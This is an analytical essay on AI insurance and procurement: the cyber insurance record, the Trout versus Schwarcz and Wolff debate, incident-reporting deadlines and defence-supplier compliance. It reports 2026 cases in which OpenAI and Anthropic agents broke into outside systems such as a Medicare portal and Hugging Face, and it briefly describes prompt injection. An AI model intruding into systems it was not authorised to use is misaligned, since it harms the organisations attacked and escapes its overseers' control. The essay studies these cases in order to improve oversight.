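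The maximum possible loss is the hardest problem because many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a $25m limit, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $250m, and $500m would cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and that a single fault would lead all of them to make a full claim at once. The expected cost is still $250m a year, but once in a century, on average, the insurer would owe $25bn. Stricter conditions for the customers would do little to prevent that, because only the model's developer can repair the fault.

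## Whether insurers' conditions make firms safer: the record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the usual comparison for AI insurance because it covers a similar risk. For about two decades, insurers have sold businesses cover against hacking and data theft, although past claims were few, attackers kept changing their methods and many customers relied on the same software. People draw opposite lessons from this record. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did, and call cyber insurance a thriving business, worth $16.5bn in the US alone. That growth does not show that insurance made customers harder to hack.

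The customers in this record are mostly ordinary businesses, so applying it to frontier developers takes some guesswork.

### What officials hoped for in 2012

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance business to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents about thefts of their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to cover the legal bills. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07m, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

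Early policies contained safety conditions. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a 2006 paper, found that insurers excluded losses caused by a failure to back up files. One sample policy also required customers to keep their systems at the standard described in their applications. The paper predicted that insurers would base premiums on each customer's spending on security.

By October 2012, when the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on cyber insurance, the government hoped that insurers would do much of a regulator's work by learning from claims which precautions prevented attacks and offering discounts to companies that took them. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, much faster than a government could change a regulation.

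### Long questionnaires and crude prices

Insurers mostly sent questionnaires, asking whether a company encrypted its data, updated its software and had a plan for responding to an attack. A company could truthfully answer yes to a question about login security and still have a few old accounts that were unprotected. A technical inspection might have found those accounts, but it would have cost money and annoyed the customer.

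Insurers could not tell careful customers from careless ones, so they set most premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore often paid the same as before.

Even a generous discount would not have paid for much security at a small company. Trout says that a typical cyber premium is between 0.05% and 0.5% of the most the policy will pay. At those rates, a $1m policy costs $500 to $5,000 a year, so a company that got half off would save at most $2,500. An insurer makes a much stronger threat when it refuses to insure the company, which would then have to bear a loss of up to $1m itself.

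### Ransomware and the demand for a second login check

Insurers began to use that threat more widely after heavy losses from ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, say that insurers did not expect the sharp rise in claims in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

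Trout dates the jump in insurers' losses to 2020 and 2021 and blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on badly protected computers and gave criminals new ways to frighten people. But if claims were already rising in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can explain only part of the increase.

Insurers settled on requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on the user's phone. According to JD Supra (2022), more insurers demanded it after a ransomware attack in May 2021 shut Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the US, for several days. In August 2022, Insurance Journal reported that most insurers required it.

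Insurers chose a good precaution in multifactor authentication (MFA). In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity, and found that more than 99.99% of those with MFA stayed secure during the study. Dedicated apps worked better than text messages. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. JD Supra cites an earlier study by Google and two universities in which MFA stopped all automated attacks and 99% of bulk phishing (mass emails that trick people into giving up passwords), but only 66% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

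### Whether insurers deserve the credit

Both studies measured how well MFA works, not whether insurers caused anyone to adopt it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making MFA standard. Insurers probably sped up adoption, since a company that needs cover has a strong reason to meet their conditions. But managers also read about the Colonial Pipeline attack, and some would have installed MFA without pressure from an insurer.

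An insurer's own figures can exaggerate its influence on security. Suppose 100 companies apply for insurance and 50 already use multifactor authentication (MFA). If the insurer rejects the other 50, all of its customers use MFA, compared with half of its applicants, even though no company has changed its security. Its claims may also fall because it insures only the safer companies.

A better study would compare similar companies whose insurers began requiring MFA at different times, and count both new MFA installations and successful attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff's two articles cite no such comparison, and neither does Trout's reply. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that cyber insurance did little for security therefore rests mainly on how insurers assessed customers and priced their policies. The inference is reasonable, but it applies less to MFA, which insurers demanded outright.

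Trout's best numbers are about insurers' finances, measured by the loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned). In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3bn in total, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. The ratio rose steeply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level.

This is good evidence that insurers can set prices that cover their losses overall, but poor evidence that their customers became safer, because a loss ratio also falls when premiums rise. An insurer that pays $70m in claims on $100m of premiums has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices while its customers and their claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35%. Trout himself says that the industry's totals are little help in judging whether insurers price individual customers accurately.

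### Travelers v. International Control Services

Insurers that require MFA also have to deal with applicants who say they have it and don't. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with about 150 employees, applied to the insurer Travelers in March 2022. Its president signed a form attesting that ICS required MFA for reading email online, for connecting from outside the office and for administrators' access to servers, backups and other important systems. Travelers issued a policy, worth $1m according to Reed Smith (2022), which began on 4 April.

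In May, attackers infected an ICS server with ransomware. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. Travelers refunded the premium and sued on 6 July to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as if it had never existed.

On 26 August, ICS and Travelers jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for any past or future claim. Each paid its own legal costs, and no judge ruled on whether Travelers' account of the login settings was correct.

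Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* explains that a US insurer can generally rescind a policy over a false answer on the application, even if it was an honest mistake. The answer must matter to the insurer's decision to offer cover, but it need not relate to the claim. A company that overstated its login checks could therefore lose cover for a stolen laptop. Lockton, a broker that helps companies with these applications, says insurers increasingly object to claims because of wrong answers.

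The lawsuit gives future applicants a reason to check their answers before signing, but Travelers could have checked them too. It told the court that attackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, and that ICS had disclosed this when it applied, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). If Travelers was right about ICS's settings, a short video call in which an administrator logged in to the server would have exposed the problem before the policy began.

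The power to rescind policies may even discourage insurers from checking customers' answers. For example, an insurer might sell $1m policies for $5,000 each to 100 customers who wrongly claim to use MFA. If three of them suffer attacks that would use up their cover, the insurer can void their policies and refund $15,000, avoiding $3m in claims while keeping $485,000 from the other 97. If it had inspected all 100 at the start, it would have paid for the inspections and perhaps lost some customers. Lawsuits and angry brokers make this less attractive in practice, but the insurer still profits from the 97 customers whose false answers are never discovered.

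Cyber insurers paid enough ransomware claims to send premiums up sharply. That record doesn't support the prediction in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *AI Insurance Won't Save You* that no customer of AI insurance will ever see a payout. A more realistic worry is that insurers will discover missing safeguards only after the harm has occurred.

### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect a repeat

Daniel Schwarcz is a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. They argue that insurers will do little to make most AI systems safer. They make an exception for risks that leave plenty of visible evidence, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

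They first argue that insurers lacked good data on cyber attacks. Companies often hid attacks because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers could not learn how often attacks happened or what they cost. Data also went out of date as attackers adapted. AI incidents may be even harder to count. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write the code for an attack, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

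Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers that lack good data to rely on questionnaires again rather than inspect each customer, because AI systems are complicated, few insurers employ people who can assess them, and brokers and customers prefer a quick form to an intrusive test. They expect premiums to be based on the customer's size and industry, so a developer that spent more on safety would pay no less for cover.

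An insurer that did want to set conditions would also have to know which ones work. Cyber insurers sometimes could not learn this even from their own claims, because the lawyers they hired to manage an attack kept the investigators' findings out of the record, where victims might have used them in court. Experts agree even less about what makes an AI system safe than they do about cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff mention an IBM study in which 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system had no access controls on their AI. They present this as a sign of how hard AI is to secure, but it could equally be a sign that access controls are a basic precaution insurers should demand. The figure would be easier to interpret if we knew how many of the companies without a breach also lacked these controls.

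Insurers protect themselves against disasters that hit many customers at once by selling less cover and excluding the worst cases. Companies then have less reason to listen to insurers about those risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will mostly help developers avoid liability, perhaps with safeguards that look good in court. They would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports. They point out that the US did not pass a law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington.

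### An older disagreement about insurers

Legal scholars argued about insurers as private regulators for years before anyone applied the idea to frontier AI. Trout traces the two sides of the debate to a pair of articles. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators because insurers also decide which precautions are worth taking and monitor the people who should take them. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

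Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to make their customers safer. If one insurer pays engineers to make a factory safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer the factory a lower premium the following year. They accepted that specialised insurers can be effective.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the simplest version of the optimistic case. The article begins with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. It also credits car insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile. These examples show that insurers can promote useful precautions, but roads, cars and laws improved over the same period as the fall in deaths, and the article does not separate the insurers'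 contribution from those improvements.

Cristian Trout works for AIUC, the AI insurer whose standard the previous section described, and Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded the company. AIUC stands to gain if governments and customers rely on insurance. Trout says he finished the research for his longer article before joining AIUC, and that the company did not fund it.

### When insurance reduces harm

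Trout's longer article is more cautious than the Philadelphia story. He accepts that insurance creates moral hazard, and argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for that. In a hypothetical case, a vendor has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year without insurance, and takes less care once insured, which raises the chance to 3%. Insurance halves the original risk if the insurer's conditions then cut the chance to 1%, but leaves the public less safe than no insurance if they cut it only to 2.5%.

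Insurers can improve safety more when a company was taking too little care to begin with. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care because they are racing for customers, their rivals also benefit from their safety research, and they could not pay for the damage from a true catastrophe. Whether insurers then make them safer depends on four factors.

How much insurers do to prevent losses depends partly on the policyholder, since inspecting one large company costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones. It also depends on the type of risk, since insurers learn little from harms that appear decades later, as with asbestos, or from attackers who keep changing tactics. Insurers that specialise in one industry, or are owned by their customers, tend to do more to prevent losses than general insurers owned by investors. Fierce competition can push insurers to undercharge and inspect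 less, though competition for large customers sometimes leads them to offer better safety advice.

Trout (2026) responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, arguing that cyber insurers have begun to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on a few compulsory controls, including multi-factor authentication (MFA). AI insurers could similarly test customers' systems by attacking them, and could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. They could also require MFA on every account that can copy a developer's model weights, though this would not stop a trusted employee from stealing them.

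He adds that even crude prices have some effect. If premiums rise with a company's size or with how widely it deploys a model, expansion costs more, and the company has a reason to slow down. This is true, but the effect depends on the size of the premium. A developer that earns billions would hardly notice a premium of $5m. Such a price also gives the developer a reason to do less of everything, including safe products, but no reason to make any one model safer.

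### Why Trout prefers a mutual for catastrophes

Ordinary businesses buy insurance against small, frequent losses, and insurers can learn from those claims as they arrive. Trout argues that insurers can't wait to learn from catastrophes, because a single claim might ruin them, so they have to work out in advance how an accident could happen and press the customer to prevent it. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. Research on pollution fits his argument. Insurance appears to have reduced large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes to have increased minor, frequent pollution.

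His main example is nuclear power. In the 1970s a US government report estimated that a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers assumed about once in 400 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one accident every four years instead of one every 200 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth, although the insurers had very little data.

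Still, Trout acknowledges that an accurate price did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the plant had liability cover from a specialised insurer. After the accident, the owners of nuclear plants set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which sells policies only to the institute's members. Safety improved greatly, but federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the mutual.

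Trout wants frontier developers to form a mutual insurer too, but he doubts they will unless governments require them to carry insurance. He contrasts two ways of writing such a law.

| Feature | Broad requirement | Trout's narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons |
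| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the named catastrophes |
| Captives (insurers owned by the company they insure) | Allowed | Barred |
| What Trout expects insurers to do | Compete on price and wait for claims | Study possible accidents and inspect developers |

After talking with insurers, Trout expected them to refuse to sell a developer much more than $500m of such cover. The developers would then have to insure one another. If five of them shared a $2bn loss equally, an accident at one would cost each of the others $400m, so each would have a good reason to inspect its rivals. If the developers failed to agree, Trout would want the government to make ordinary insurers share the risk through a joint company.

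A mutual would also carry risks. Its members would see one another's weaknesses, so they would have to protect trade secrets, and the largest members could write standards that suit themselves. They would also share an interest in releasing models quickly. Trout sees another problem in negligence law, which makes a company liable only if it was careless by the standards of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can then keep claims down by keeping those standards low. He therefore wants developers to be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless. Even so, if an accident caused $50bn of damage and the developer had a $2bn policy, the developer, the victims or the government would have to cover the other $48bn.

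### What evidence would settle the dispute

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to avoid paying for inspections, while Trout thinks they will pay when enough is at stake. Simple arithmetic supports both predictions, because premiums vary so much in size. An insurer that earns $5,000 from a policy cannot spend $1m on an audit. But Trout's contacts suggested that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6% to 10% of the amount insured each year. At a 6% rate, a $300m policy would bring in $18m a year, and a $1m audit would use about 5.6% of that income. Insurers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how many policies they issue after a technical test, and how often a test leads them to refuse cover or demand a repair.

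Inspection must then change what customers do. One American study that Trout cites found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer once monitoring began. A similar study of AI vendors could measure how often their systems failed before and after an insurer started testing them, and compare the change with that among vendors still waiting for their first test.

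Both sides want laws that make companies report more loss data. Trout thinks insurers can also learn from their own tests, while Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will collect enough data unless governments make companies report incidents. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a proper way to verify customers' controls. A useful database of AI incidents would therefore record which safeguards were actually working at the time of each incident, a detail that cyber insurers' lawyers sometimes kept out of the files.

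Even with a perfect database, insurers could answer only some questions. Suppose 2% of vendors make a claim each year, and an insurer wants to know whether a safeguard cuts that to 1%. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, the insurer would need about 2,300 vendors with the safeguard and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. There may eventually be enough vendors for that, but there will never be 4,600 frontier developers, so anyone who insures them against catastrophe will have to rely on tests, inspections and reasoning about how an accident might happen.

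The disagreement about competition may be the easiest to resolve, because the market has changed since cyber insurers began demanding MFA. At that time, ransomware had made cover expensive and customers had few alternatives. Trout says that premiums have since fallen to their pre-pandemic level, so customers can shop around again. If insurers now waive the requirement for applicants who complain, or accept a signature where they once asked for proof, then competition rewards laxity, as Schwarcz and Wolff believe. Trout also says that insurers agree on MFA, which suggests that the requirement has lasted. Insurers' application forms from 2019 to today would show whether it has, and a sample of their customers' login settings would show whether insurers enforce it.

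## After signature: incident notices, inspection and penalties

The developer may replace or retrain the model during a contract, so the buyer has to keep checking for breaches and decide how to respond to any it finds. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and the dates show how long a frontier developer can take to report an incident. The longest record of buyers enforcing costly conditions comes from US defence suppliers, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

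### What the buyer has to do

The table lists the buyer's main tasks. The costs and reasons are judgements based on what each task involves, not survey results.

| Task | Cost to the buyer | Why buyers skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Read notices of changes to the model | A few hours of a specialist's time for each notice | Most changes turn out to be harmless |
| Repeat the safety tests | Staff time or an evaluator's fee after each major change | The budget covered one test, before the purchase |
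| Handle incident reports | Someone on duty to read, investigate and respond | Serious reports are rare |
| Suspend the model | Staff do the work by hand, or it stops | The disruption is certain and the harm is only possible |
| Claim damages | Lawyers' fees and proof of a loss | A liability cap may leave little to win |
| Terminate the contract | Moving data, testing a replacement, retraining staff | The replacement may be no safer |

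Repeating tests after each model change can be expensive. Suppose a city reruns the 500-question chatbot test from the earlier example, and two employees each spend two minutes judging every answer. That takes about 33 hours, or $2,000 at $60 an hour. If the vendor changes the model every two months, the city spends $12,000 a year, which could be more than it pays for the chatbot. The city could instead rerun 100 random questions for $400 and use the full set only after a large drop. But with a score of 82%, the margin of error on 100 questions is about 7.5 percentage points, so the city would miss a small decline.

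Legal 500 reports that GSA's clause requires contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. This advance notice makes retesting possible, but an agency with no money for a second test will file the notice without retesting.

### How long developers took to report incidents

The best-documented incident involves Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI said it found no evidence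 that the agent had reached patient records.

The timeline also includes the attack on Hugging Face and three breaches by Anthropic's models. The dates for the attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. Anadolu Agency described the breaches in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
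|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breach three organisations during badly configured evaluations |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its three breaches |
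| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister announces the breach |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for up to 55 of those days, then waited at least 29 more after discovering it. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to write by 15 August at the latest, so its email was at least 26 days late by that standard.

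OpenAI apparently had no contractual deadline for giving notice. Its agent was doing an internal evaluation, not working for Services Australia, and the company sent its report to an address for security tips from the public. US defence contracts and GSA's clause do include 72-hour deadlines. But according to MeriTalk, GSA's applies to security incidents that affect the language model an agency has bought and may affect government data. If a developer's research agent broke into a customer's website, the developer could argue that the clause did not apply. A drafter could close this gap by requiring notice whenever any of the developer's systems, released or not, enters the customer's systems without permission.

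Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The chance of detection, a term in the compliance rule, depended almost entirely on the company that had caused the harm.

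A deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage a developer from looking. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing possible incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations. A less thorough developer would spend less and have fewer organisations to notify. A contract can counter this by requiring the developer to search the records of any agent with internet access within a fixed period, such as a week.

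A reporting deadline would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which knew about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. In the Anthropic case, about three months or more passed between the first breaches and the public announcement, but the dates do not show how long the company knew about the breaches before announcing them.

The Medicare emails also show that a prompt notice can go unread. OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Naming a duty officer and a telephone number in a contract would cost very little and could have saved several days.

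The agency also did not want the public to know immediately. Its chief information security officer told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public found out two weeks after the email. An organisation may need a few days to repair a fault before criminals hear about it, so a contract should set one deadline for telling the customer and a later one for telling everyone else.

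OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, along with six incident reports that did not include the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Kwon later promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Kwon made this promise after a prime minister had publicly criticised the company, and a customer can't enforce it unless it is in the contract. Australia is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

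### What US defence suppliers said and what assessors found

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. Since 2016 the Department has required these companies to follow 110 security controls from a government standard, NIST SP 800-171, but for years it mostly relied on their own assurances that they did.

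A supplier scores itself on a scale from 110, with every control in place, to −203, with none, so each missing control takes off about 2.8 points on average. In the few cases where both the supplier's score and the assessed score are public, the gap can be large. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself 110, but government assessors gave it −170, according to National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026). DTC's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), a post by a company that sells compliance services, describes a similar case in which MORSE Corp claimed 104 when its actual score was −142.

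These examples come from fraud settlements, so they are probably among the worst. The only direct comparison for suppliers in general comes from a press release by HCRS, another vendor, which repeats someone else's claim that audits found errors at 75% of the contractors that said they met every requirement. The release omits how many companies the auditors examined and how serious the errors were.

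There is better evidence on which controls fail. Smithers' *Top Ten CMMC Controls Not Met* reports that the Department's assessors found 883 failures in 117 assessments between 2019 and 2022, about seven or eight per company. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, by two of the assessors' colleagues (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists the ten most common. The control that failed most often was encryption that meets a federal standard, followed by multi-factor authentication, the login check that Travelers accused its customer of overstating.

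Most of the other eight are routine jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, fixing flaws, reviewing logs and rehearsing the response to an attack. A company can quickly write a policy on any of these, but it has to keep doing the work, which customers can't see. Five of the ten are also among 16 controls that more than 80% of assessed companies had failed to implement, according to a 2019 study published by Inside Cybersecurity. AI developers seem likely to show similar neglect in guarding their model weights.

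The Department's inspector general warned it in five audits between 2018 and 2023 that suppliers were using the controls inconsistently. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) lists recommendations that the Department had not carried out, including one to have contracting officers confirm that suppliers complied. Some had been open for more than 1,500 days.

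### The attempt to replace self-assessment

In 2019 the Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from "self-attestation", according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Under the current design, companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. A company that handles sensitive defence information must pass an outside assessment of the 110 controls every three years. For the most critical information, government assessors check those controls and 24 more.

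Suppliers objected to the cost, and the Department simplified the programme in 2021. It estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO also warned that there might not be enough assessors. There were 92 authorised assessment firms by December 2025. GAO feared that the Department would respond to shortages by granting waivers, which could undermine the programme if they became common.

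The first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. The second phase was to make outside assessments a general condition of contracts a year later, but the Department suspended it on 13 July 2026. In its memorandum, the Department complained of "significant and often prohibitive burdens", according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). In September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments.

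More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A task force has since proposed reforms, but the pause was still in force when small suppliers testified to Congress on 18 November. The head of a five-person company said he had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make the necessary repairs (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). He wanted the Department to mark sensitive information more accurately so that fewer companies would need the controls, but he did not want the controls weakened.

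The 110 controls remain compulsory, and the government still inspects some suppliers itself. But the pause came before outside assessments were widespread, so nobody can yet compare suppliers' security with and without them.

In an annual survey, companies' average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026 as the assessments approached, having never been above zero before 2025, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Over the same period, the share of companies extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%, having been 94% in 2024 (MeriTalk (2026)). Companies may have fixed some faults and noticed others because they expected to be assessed. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with these requirements.

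The averages also mean that the typical supplier admitted to serious gaps. At 2.8 points per control, even a score of 51 implies about 20 missing controls. The Department lets suppliers write plans to fix their gaps, so a low score is not automatically a breach. But a buyer that keeps accepting such plans gives suppliers little reason to carry them out.

Most suppliers have so far continued the work despite the removal of the outside check. In a survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out the assessments, 78.2% of companies were still pursuing certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) adds that only 23.3% of main contractors were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers. Redspin profits from certification, and some companies had probably already paid for the work when it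 conducted the survey in the summer.

### When a false statement becomes fraud

The False Claims Act gives the US government a remedy that private customers lack. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A bill can count as false if the company has concealed that it isn't meeting an important condition of payment. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

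On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and a related company, which work in defence and aerospace, would pay $13m in the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), half was restitution, so the companies paid twice the loss rather than three times. They admitted no liability. Their former director of security, who said managers had ignored his warnings, brought the case and will receive $2.35m. ILC's consultants had allegedly found dozens of missing controls in 2018 and again in 2024 (Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026)).

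LOGZONE, which had the 280-point gap between its claimed and assessed scores, settled for much less, agreeing in June to pay $507,144 over two Navy contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Government assessors uncovered that case without a whistleblower, but insiders started the cases behind 11 of the first 17 cybersecurity settlements. Insiders know whether a control exists, and the Act pays them to report a missing one.

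Still, a supplier's chance of having to pay is tiny. Even if only 100,000 of the Department's suppliers hold sensitive information, 17 settlements in five years is fewer than one for every 5,000 of them. At those odds, the risk of a $13m settlement adds only about $2,200 to the average company's expected costs. A company that is breaking the rules faces worse odds, but even if they were ten times worse, its expected cost would be only about $22,000, compared with the $200,000 quote for getting certified. The expected cost of a settlement is therefore not enough to explain why so many suppliers comply. They may also fear losing contracts or want to protect their own secrets.

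None of these settlements concerns a statement about the safety of an AI model, and the Act appears to be untested on that question. A case could exist without the public knowing, because whistleblowers file their lawsuits under seal. The closest precedent may be a case in which a biotechnology company paid $9.8m in 2025 over claims that it had falsely certified the cybersecurity of its medical devices. It concerned the design of a product, as a case about an AI model would. Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement* notes that the whistleblower sued even though no data breach had occurred.

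Suppose a developer tells an agency that an outside laboratory tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release, but no test took place. The agency pays $10m. If a court treated the whole payment as the government's loss, the developer could owe $30m. The developer would argue that the model worked and the agency lost little or nothing. It would also argue that the test did not matter to the agency, since the government has to show that the broken condition was central to the deal. The second argument is a good reason for agencies to follow OMB's advice and mark important requirements as material to payment.

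The Act could also help when the agency has no contract with the developer, a problem that weakened GSA's clause. The Act also applies to a company that causes someone else to submit a false claim, which is why the allegations against ILC covered work it did as a subcontractor. A developer could therefore be liable if it gives a reseller a false test report, knowing that the reseller will use the report to sell to an agency.

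### When the buyer cannot afford to enforce

A buyer that depends on one model can find it very expensive to act on a breach, however strong its legal case.

Suppose an agency finds that a developer has skipped a required safety test. The agency values the lost protection at $2m, but switching to another model would cost $4m because the agency would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its own tests and retrain its staff. It therefore complains but keeps paying. The developer can make the same calculation, so the agency's threat to leave was weak from the start. Continuing to pay may also weaken a later fraud case, because the developer can argue that the agency knew about the missing test and did not consider it important.

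The government's conduct suggests that the pressure to keep buying can be strong. ILC Astrospace, the related company in the ILC case, allegedly posted no security score for almost four years, which should have made it ineligible for new defence contracts. A contracting officer could have discovered this by checking a database. The Department could replace almost any one of its suppliers, but not thousands at once. At the November hearing, the co-owner of a manufacturing company warned that strict enforcement could drive out the few specialists who do work such as heat treatment.

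The Defense Department's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products suggests that even a buyer determined to drop a supplier needs time. Australia's government depends on AI companies in a different way. It severely criticised OpenAI over the Medicare breach and is considering whether the agent's actions broke the law, but it also wants American AI companies to invest in the country.

A buyer can reduce its dependence on a developer before it signs. GSA's clause requires contractors to help agencies export their data in standard formats, which removes one obstacle to leaving, but the agency would still have to find out whether another model can do the work. It could keep a second developer's product tested and ready, provided that product runs on a different underlying model. If this costs a hypothetical $300,000 a year and cuts the cost of switching from $4m to $1m, leaving over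 the skipped test becomes worthwhile.

Smaller penalties also help, because a buyer is more likely to use them. An agency whose only remedy is termination will usually do nothing. If the contract lets it withhold 10% of each month's fee until the missing test report arrives, it can enforce the condition and keep using the model. On a $10m annual contract, it would withhold about $83,000 a month. This would not persuade a developer to pay for a $5m test, but it would be enough to make one submit an overdue report it had already drafted.
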